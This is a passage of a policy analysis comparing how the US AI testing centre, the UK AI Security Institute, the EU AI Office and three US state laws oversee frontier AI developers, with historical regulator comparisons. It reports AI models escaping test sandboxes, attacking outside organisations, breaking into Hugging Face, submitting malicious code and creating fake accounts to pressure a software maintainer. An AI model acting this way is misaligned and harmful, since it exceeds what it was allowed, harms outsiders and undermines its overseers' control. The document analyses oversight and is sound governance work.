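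The clearest signs of political control concern the centre itself. According to Transformer, White House officials chose to remove Burns partly because they disliked Anthropic. In the spring, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information). The Associated Press reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That report relies on two anonymous former officials, but it is consistent with the October plan.

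A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions about AI. Supporters told the Associated Press that the change could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for moving closer is reasonable after June, when the centre had the technical knowledge but other people made the decision. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Congress made the opposite choice for the NTSB in 1974, but the NTSB is entitled to a written answer to its recommendations. The centre is not, so it may have good reason to work closer to decision-makers.

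There is also evidence of industry influence, mostly on the White House. Sacks's objections and the worry about competitiveness came shortly before the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. Business leaders took part in the argument over Anthropic, and the accord leaves companies to police themselves. Stigler's theory would also predict the sort of restriction that starts with one company's complaint and ends with another company's products off the market, although the complaint may have been sincere.

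But an industry that had captured the government would presumably not have let it shut down a leading developer's best models. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted a weak regulator. Perhaps it would rather have competent testers decide than presidential advisers fighting among themselves. Britain's embryo researchers similarly wanted a regulator because the likely alternative was worse.

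The administration's treatment of Anthropic also raises the concern that officials might use control over releases to punish a company they dislike. The War Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the two sides were fighting in court, so some observers suspected that the June letter was part of the same dispute. OpenAI also had to delay its next model, and the Commerce Department lifted Anthropic's restrictions within three weeks, which may be evidence against retaliation. But the government hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders can't rule it out. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model and refusing it to the other, or holding back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. A secret standard for releases would make either abuse hard to detect.

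On balance, there is clearer evidence that politicians controlled the testing centre than that industry captured it. Companies do not seem to have needed to win over its staff, since they could approach the decision-makers directly. That makes the usual remedies for capture, such as limits on officials taking industry jobs, less relevant here than a fixed term for the director or a legal right to publish.

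### Bills to put the centre into law

No statute sets out the centre's duties, so an administration can reshape it at will. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in the last week of June, would write the centre's existing work into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, twice its present appropriation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do much the same work, but "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

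Some members wanted to authorise closer to $100 million, but a House rule stopped them from formally introducing their amendments because the Appropriations Committee had set a $20 million ceiling. The higher figure came from the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That draft has little chance in the current Congress, mainly because it would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats will accept.

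The smaller bill also orders a study of whether the centre needs more authority and whether it should leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the scientific agency that houses it. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department. They worry that the Commerce Department, which oversees the institute, exists to promote economic growth, and that this could conflict with holding back a dangerous product. The Bureau of Mines had the same conflict over coal. A security department would have less reason to favour sales, but it would probably publish even less.

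Neither bill would let the centre block a model. Three other bills before Congress, including the SAFE AI Act, would give the government that power. Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, the centre would license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess developers' safety practices. Frontier developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations, just as coal mine owners in the 1940s did not have to follow federal inspectors' advice.

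## The UK AI Security Institute: strong expertise, no legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute has no more legal power over developers than its American counterpart, but it has far more money and still publishes its assessments of named models. That makes it the best current test of whether an advisory start builds capacity. The government chose this approach deliberately. Rishi Sunak announced the institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), where he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", and decided to build expertise inside government instead.

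### What three years of testing built

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Because the money is split across these purposes, the institute should expect only part of it.

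Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. People also move from government to AI companies. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Clifford's case concerns a different body, but the institute's staff presumably know such jobs exist.

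By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). That month it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests. Longterm Wiki's copy of the institute's review of 2025 also lists a study of AI persuasion, published in the journal *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

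Some of the AI Security Institute's findings are unwelcome to developers. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which tamper with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models. An institute too loyal to its staff's former employers would probably not have reported this.

So an advisory body can build expertise quickly, but being advisory may have contributed little to the institute's success. The American centre has the same status, so money and political backing probably explain most of the difference between the two. A regulator with the same budget might have hired the same people, but Britain has not tried giving a regulator that much money for AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) noted that the government had allocated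 £400 million to the AI Security Institute up to the end of the decade, but only £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI. Many of those regulators had legal powers but few people who understood the technology.

The institute also made a serious mistake in July 2026, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking test with internet access switched on. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted. The institute stopped the relevant tests, investigated and published the results. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the institute was restricting internet access and introducing real-time monitoring, and that existing good practice would almost certainly have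 prevented this incident and the similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. An adviser that runs dangerous experiments can therefore do harm even if nobody has to follow its advice.

### Who decides what to do about a finding

Developers do fix flaws that the institute finds. Its review of 2025 mentions working with them to address critical vulnerabilities before release, and Narayan told Computer Weekly much the same, though neither names a model or a flaw. The companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable are more specific about what the institute found. Because no law required repairs, the developer decided each time whether the flaw mattered enough to fix and when the model was ready.

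Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* recounts that Anthropic judged the first Mythos model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and instead gave selected businesses early access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences. The institute examined the model's dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic chose the businesses, and the British government would have had no formal say even if it had disagreed with the plan.

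Anthropic was being cautious, so this was an easy case. A harder case would be a model that the developer wanted to sell but the institute thought unsafe. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, praised the institute's work as "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and a company reach different assessments.

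The institute's influence on ministers is easier to see. At the end of November 2026, its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though with a lot of uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read their conclusion aloud to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He also asked the institute to publish the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

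The institute has moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. Being closer to the prime minister probably helps it. The American centre's staff have also been moving closer to the White House, but they have lost the right to publish. Nothing in British law would stop a future prime minister from silencing the institute too.

### The law that Labour promised

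The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, quoted by Ritchie, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won that year's election. By September, according to the Tony Blair Institute, the press was reporting that a bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body. Sixteen companies had made the latest commitments at a summit in Seoul that year, promising among other things to assess their models' risks and decide in advance which risks would be intolerable.

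The government also told a Commons committee that it would soon consult on a frontier AI law and put the institute on a statutory footing (Radmore, in *Government responds on governance of AI*). ControlAI cites a promise of this kind to support its plan to make the institute a regulator. But a statutory footing need not include any power over developers. The law could just set out the institute's duties and protect it from ministers.

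No such bill has appeared. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain "binding regulatory functions", and Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave nearly the same answer.

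Regulating at the point of use means, for example, that the financial regulator oversees how banks use AI. This makes sense for risks that depend on the setting, but a bank cannot retrain the model it rents. Ritchie argues that if the government wants models to resist jailbreaks, it should ask the few companies that develop them, because their thousands of customers can't fix the problem.

Ministers became less definite in 2026 about whether to legislate. In August, Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). The comparison doesn't help his case much, because the institute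 has inspectors but no law for them to enforce. By his own account, Parliament appointed the factory inspectors because nobody was enforcing the laws it had already passed to protect child workers.

A week later, on 19 October, the government did seek some powers by proposing an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Its stated aim was to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in a hostile account titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer might fall within the bill's scope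 because an energy company or data centre relied on its model.

At the end of November the government was still promising to pass the bill. If Smith's reading is right, Britain may gain powers to require information and impose penalties through a cyber security law, with much less debate than a frontier AI bill would have received. The government would hold those powers, and the institute might remain an adviser.

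The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since argued against a general AI law, telling the BBC that one could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The case for waiting has changed much as Collingridge predicted. In 2023 the government said it knew too little to legislate. Three years later it has a well-informed institute that is worried about losing control of AI, and a senior minister says the country depends too much on the technology to risk a law.

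### Losing access to models

Reynolds's concern is reasonable, because no major developer of general-purpose models is under British control. Smith adds that defenders need the best models to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. She cites GovAI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the US.

Those figures are weak evidence about a frontier AI law, since Britain did not have one. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* discusses uncertainty over how data protection rules apply to chatbots, though regulators later reduced that uncertainty. It found no case in the first five months of 2026 in which a company delayed or withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK. It suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier than European regulation. Britain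 lost access to Anthropic's Fable in June because of an American order, despite having no AI law of its own.

The institute's testing was vulnerable in the same way. According to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed this decision, all before October 2026. Neither the companies nor the administration had commented when the article was published. The next day, the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)), which fits the story.

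The institute had done nothing to offend the companies, so good relations were not enough to guarantee access. A legal right to test models would have given developers a reason to refuse Washington's request, which was apparently not binding. That right would have been much weaker against a binding American order, because the companies' headquarters, staff and unreleased models are mostly in the United States. Britain's main leverage is that developers want to sell there, but a developer under pressure from both governments might launch in Britain late or not at all.

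### Should the institute become the regulator?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, proposed a different solution on 13 July 2026. It wants a dedicated regulator that could set conditions for the public release of models, intervene when someone identifies a harm and compel developers to provide models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It thinks the AI Security Institute has world-class technical capacity but that its work is disconnected from regulatory action. Under this proposal, if testers found that a model would help people build a biological weapon, the regulator could make its release conditional on a better safeguard. At present the testers can only tell the developer and warn ministers.

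The MPs' November report supports much of this diagnosis. It lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, require incident reports and halt a release. The list also covers companies' internal use of models before release, which conditions on public release might miss.

The main objection to giving the AI Security Institute enforcement powers is that companies would stop cooperating candidly. A Tony Blair Institute paper called for a law to make the AI Security Institute independent but opposed making it a regulator, because that would undermine its standing as a trusted technical body and its productive relationship with industry. Companies helped to shape the paper, and they naturally prefer a tester that cannot punish them. The worry is still plausible, because a developer that volunteers an unreleased model and describes its own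 doubts about it gives the AI Security Institute more than most laws could compel.

ControlAI would accept that risk and turn the institute into the regulator. This would give the country's best testers the power to act on their findings, and the government would not have to recruit a second team from a small pool of experts. But whenever developers spoke informally to the institute, they would be speaking to their regulator. The institute is also badly placed to make impartial decisions about individual companies, because it currently sits inside the Cabinet Office and has a senior official who also advises the prime minister.

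Ritchie prefers two separate bodies with strict limits on what they can tell each other, much as American aviation separates its investigators from its enforcers. The institute already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators, so developers have some reason to trust this arrangement. Ritchie also doubts that companies will stay open with the institute voluntarily. They currently get a useful free service, but they may be less willing to share models as the models become more dangerous. A company that learns about a new risk from the institute could also find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim.

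Under strict separation, the regulator may not learn what the institute knows. If the institute privately discovers that a model is dangerous and cannot tell the regulator, the regulator has to discover the danger itself, with fewer experts. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the AI Security Institute to share relevant information with existing regulators. Sharing solves that problem but gives companies more reason to be guarded.

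A workable compromise might separate required testing from voluntary testing. The regulator could order a formal test before release and have the institute's scientists carry it out, and both bodies would receive the results. Research that developers volunteer at earlier stages would stay confidential unless it revealed an imminent danger. Developers would still hold some things back, but they could not avoid the formal test by cooperating less. The regulator would also need enough experts of its own to understand the results and defend its decisions in court.

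## The EU and American states: legal duties first, enforcement on a fixed date

The EU's AI Act sets dates for both legal duties and enforcement, whereas Britain's ministers have never given a firm date for their frontier AI law. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models have had legal duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to punish breaches since 2 August 2026. California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, all of which include fines, but Illinois doesn't require developers to hire auditors until 2028.

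### A year of duties without fines

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

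For the first year, the Commission could not fine a company that ignored these duties, and its AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, could not compel companies to provide information or access to their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Until then, the AI Office had little more power over developers than the American testing centre, but developers knew when that would change.

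Companies' main guide during that year was a voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it. The Commission also published guidelines on how it interprets the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither document binds companies or courts, but together they are the most authoritative interpretation until a court rules.

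A company that refuses to join the White House accord has no obligations under it. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the European code but still has all its duties under the Act, and must find its own way to show that it complies. Having those duties either way probably made signing more attractive to companies, although the list of signatories doesn't show how carefully each one follows the code.

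The Commission also recruited outside experts, but late. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a 60-member Scientific Panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most members work in universities, and no more than three can come from any one country. The panel had met only once by the end of July, when the Commission also announced a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a secure channel for whistleblowers, both described in its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The whistleblower channel could be valuable because it lets an engineer at an AI company confide in officials with power over head office, as Braithwaite's coal mine safety directors did.

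### Thirty-eight people on AI safety

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams when its enforcement powers took effect. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Virkkunen had earlier put the safety unit at just over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, said only about 35 people work on enforcement. Her figure is close to the size of the compliance team, so she may not be counting the safety specialists as enforcement staff.

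Even the higher staff count is small for the AI Office's work. METR's investigators needed six days at OpenAI to produce a preliminary account of one incident, and the AI Office has to look into incidents at two companies while supervising every other provider of an advanced model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no enforcement duties, has more than 100 technical staff.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work, which would enlarge the AI Office by about a quarter. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so the staff would arrive at least five months after the powers take effect. The US Bureau of Mines also got most of its inspectors at the same time as its enforcement powers or later. A legislature could set a date for adding staff as well as for new powers, but the AI Act left hiring to annual budgets.

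Touzet proposes dealing with the shortage by concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, because a provider of a modest chatbot can do much less damage. The AI Office's safety team would then have to judge which models are the most capable.

### The first test of the new powers

The powers took effect less than two weeks after it became public that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had stayed silent. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

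Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that officials judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

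This is useful evidence about information powers because the AI Office dealt with the same two companies about the same incidents, first by relying on what they volunteered and then by using its legal powers. What the companies volunteered did not tell officials enough. They might have volunteered more if asked again, but after August officials no longer had to rely on voluntary disclosure.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that officials had wanted to know whether the agents hit any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet accused either company of breaking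 the law.

Its main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the law doesn't cover them. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both readings are reasonable. A company needs room to test a dangerous model before release, and treating every failed experiment as a violation would discourage testing. But these tests hurt outsiders, and the exemption presumably exists because research seldom does.

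If the lawyers are right, the Commission could have every enforcement power and still be unable to use any of them on an internal research model like the one behind much of the Hugging Face attack. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question of whether the law covers models that escape from tests.

The European Commission could therefore lose in court, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did over railway rates. The European Commission's guidelines and code would help it argue that the Act covers internal risks, but a court could disagree with both.

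Officials may also hesitate to enforce the law for political reasons. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve", and Touzet thinks the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years. A Commission official emphasised "constructive dialogue" with companies. Ayres and Braithwaite would also start with dialogue, but if the Commission never opens a case, it will start to look like one of what they call "benign big guns", regulators with strong powers they rarely use.

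### The dates that moved

Legislators can change a date as easily as any other part of a law. In September 2025 the Commission was considering a "stop the clock" mechanism for parts of the Act. Virkkunen said she opposed a delay, but stressed that technical standards had to be ready and national authorities in place (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). A later law, the AI Omnibus, nevertheless postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a product already regulated by other EU laws.

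The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. One likely reason is that the AI Office enforces them itself, whereas much of the rest of the Act relies on authorities in each member state. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it was still reminding governments to appoint those authorities and give them enough resources.

A scheduled power is therefore less certain than the statute suggests, but more certain than a promise to legislate. Companies that oppose a scheduled power have to persuade legislators to pass a new law against it, whereas in Britain, which has only promised legislation, there will be no power to oppose unless ministers act.

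### Three state laws on one model

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious incidents to the state.

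New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that legislators sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House by 110 votes to 0. Companies have a simple reason to want matching laws, since one set of paperwork is cheaper than three, but their support could also be a sign of capture. The laws are a poor tool for keeping newcomers out, though, because the revenue threshold spares small developers.

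| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who seeks the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
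| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | From 2028 |

New York comes closest to setting up a specialised regulator. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the new office power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* adds that the department can consider further reporting requirements, charge developers fees to fund the work, and impose penalties of up to $1,000 a day. In California, changes to the law's definitions have to go back to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's power to make rules is an obvious advantage when the technology changes within months, provided the office hires people who know what to ask for.

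The department's acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, cited its experience balancing innovation with safeguards in finance, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. Financial regulators know how to examine a company's internal controls and write rules that survive in court, but that experience helps less in deciding whether a model could escape from a test.

### Small fines

The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, but the developer's first fine in any of the three states could not exceed $1 million, or 0.005 percent of its revenue.

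The state fines would do little to deter a developer that cared only about money. In the earlier example, a developer could save $20 million by skipping its safety work. Even if officials were certain to catch it, California would need to prove 20 separate violations before the fines matched that saving. New York's daily penalty would add up to $365,000 over a year.

The fines may still have some effect, because a state attorney general's lawsuit would embarrass a company and might worry its customers. The chance of detection may matter more than the size of the fine, as it seems to have in mines and nursing homes. But the state laws depend mostly on what developers report, so the chance of detection may be low too.

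### Why Illinois put off the audits

The first version of the Illinois bill would have taken effect in 2027. Legislators moved the date to 2028 while clarifying who could be an auditor and what an audit should include (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). Under the law the governor signed in July 2026, some duties begin on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. The law firm Skadden says in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the extra time lets developers build their compliance programmes.

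The other question was whether there were enough competent auditors. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. The delay allows time to find out who is right. It is also easier to defend than a general delay in enforcement, because developers must report incidents in the meantime.

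Illinois tried to deal with the conflict of interest in companies paying their own inspectors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, forbids developers and auditors to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, and must employ or hire people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. These safeguards are stronger than anything in the White House accord, though the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one the next year.

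The audit is also narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including by following the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The public and state officials receive a copy with sensitive material removed, so they may struggle to tell a weak framework from a strong one.

### Penalties before expertise

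The three states gave themselves the power to impose fines before they had much technical expertise of their own. The main agencies in California and Illinois deal with emergencies, and New York's deals with banks and insurers. California has at least hired from the field. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, notes that one of its co-authors now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, has joined OpenAI, so the state and the AI companies appear to be recruiting from the same small group of people.

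Carnegie's report explains why this order might be reasonable. SB 53 is meant to ease a version of Collingridge's dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that legislators can use later. The companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute generally favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that compulsory transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

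The argument works best for duties that are easy to check. An official does not need to understand a model to see that its developer published no framework or reported an incident three weeks late. A regulator can sensibly fine developers for missing paperwork before it has deep expertise, much as Frances Kelsey could refuse weak evidence about thalidomide.

Other parts of the laws are much harder to enforce. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, Illinois can also fine developers for failing to follow their own frameworks or for making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer says its model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, the attorney general needs experts to show that this is wrong. The law also excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, and both conditions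 can be disputed in court.

The states may also learn less from incident reports than legislators hoped. Under the Illinois bill, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get round controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack. The bill also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These may prove more useful than incident reports, because they could give officials in Illinois some view of unreleased models while the Commission is still arguing about whether its law covers them.

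The Carnegie paper argues that SB 53 is not enough. It calls on California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government hears about serious incidents. It also warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI.

Eight days after their report came out, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a much stronger law. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that it would give the state an emergency power to shut AI down, set baseline safety standards, require outside oversight and cap recursive self-improvement. If the legislature passes it, and Congress does not override state laws, California will have moved from disclosure to emergency orders in far less time than Congress took to give the Interstate Commerce Commission power over rates. It is hard to tell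 how much of the proposal came from experience with SB 53 and how much from the summer's escapes. A shutdown power would also make the shortage of experts more serious, because officials might have only hours to decide whether an emergency was real.

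## What the cases show about capacity, capture and timing

If California adopts a shutdown power in the next year or so, it will have added emergency orders to its disclosure rules faster than almost any regulator in the table below added an important power to its original ones.

| Body | First powers | Next power | Years between | Trigger | Capacity gained | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
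| Massachusetts railway board, 1869 | Demand information, publish advice | Control of railways' accounts | 7 | The board's own requests | Knowledge of accidents and rates | Mixed |
| Interstate Commerce Commission, 1887 | Condemn rates, then go to court | Maximum rates | 19 | Court defeats and political pressure | Little, as courts blocked much of its work | Some early leniency, strong from the 1920s |
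| Bureau of Mines, 1910 | Research and training | Right to enter mines | 31 | Rising deaths | Strong research | Little |
| Bureau of Mines, 1941 | Enter mines and recommend | Limited closure orders | 11 | An explosion | Knowledge of individual mines | Little, but it also promoted mining |
| US food and drug officials, 1906 | Seize goods and prosecute after sale | Safety evidence before sale | 32 | 105 deaths | Laboratory skill, experience in court | Little |
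| British embryo research, 1985 | Voluntary licences | Compulsory licences | 6 | A planned law and fear of a ban | Working rules and site visits | A conflict of interest |
| NTSB, 1967 | Investigate by right and recommend | None | 59 so far | None | Strong | Little |
| US AI testing centre, 2023 | Voluntary tests | None | 3 so far | None | Skilled staff, mostly secret results | Political control |
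| UK AI Security Institute, 2023 | Voluntary tests, publication | None | 3 so far | None | Strong | Little so far |
| EU AI Office, 2025 | Oversee duties without compulsion | Demand information, impose fines | 1 | A date in the law | A small staff | Too early to tell |

The completed waits ranged from one to 32 years. The two shortest were in the EU and in British embryo research, where someone had written down the next step before the weaker stage began. In Britain that step was only a committee's recommendation, so a credible plan may help even when it isn't law.

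Federal regulators of American metal and other non-coal mines also gained enforcement powers quickly. According to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, Congress let federal officials enter these mines in 1961 to study injuries, and in 1966 it let inspectors order people out of them. In coal mining, the move from research to closure orders had taken 42 years. By the 1960s legislators had the coal law to copy, which presumably saved time.

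### Advisory years and expertise

Most of the advisory bodies learned a good deal. The Bureau of Mines worked out how to stop coal dust exploding, the Massachusetts commissioners found they could not compare railways without uniform accounts, and Britain's AI institute built a large testing team in three years. The American testing centre may have learned as much per dollar, but outsiders can't check because it can't publish its assessments.

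Regulators gained mostly technical knowledge as advisers. A regulator also has to know what evidence will satisfy a judge and how companies will try to evade orders, and advisers get little practice at either. American food and drug officials discovered the gaps in the 1906 law by losing cases like the one over Banbar. Staff and money also often came late. The Bureau of Mines tripled its coal inspectors in little more than a year, but only after the 1969 law. The FDA did most to shape clinical trials once it could refuse a drug.

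These cases support starting with an advisory body as a way to learn about a technology, if the body has money and access. They give much less reason to expect that the same body will be ready to enforce rules later.

### Capture and weak regulators

The best-documented cases of capture in these histories involved agencies with strong powers. The Interstate Commerce Commission could set prices when it helped railways compete against lorries in the 1930s, and the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX. The NTSB, which cannot require companies or regulators to make changes, has criticised manufacturers and the FAA for decades.

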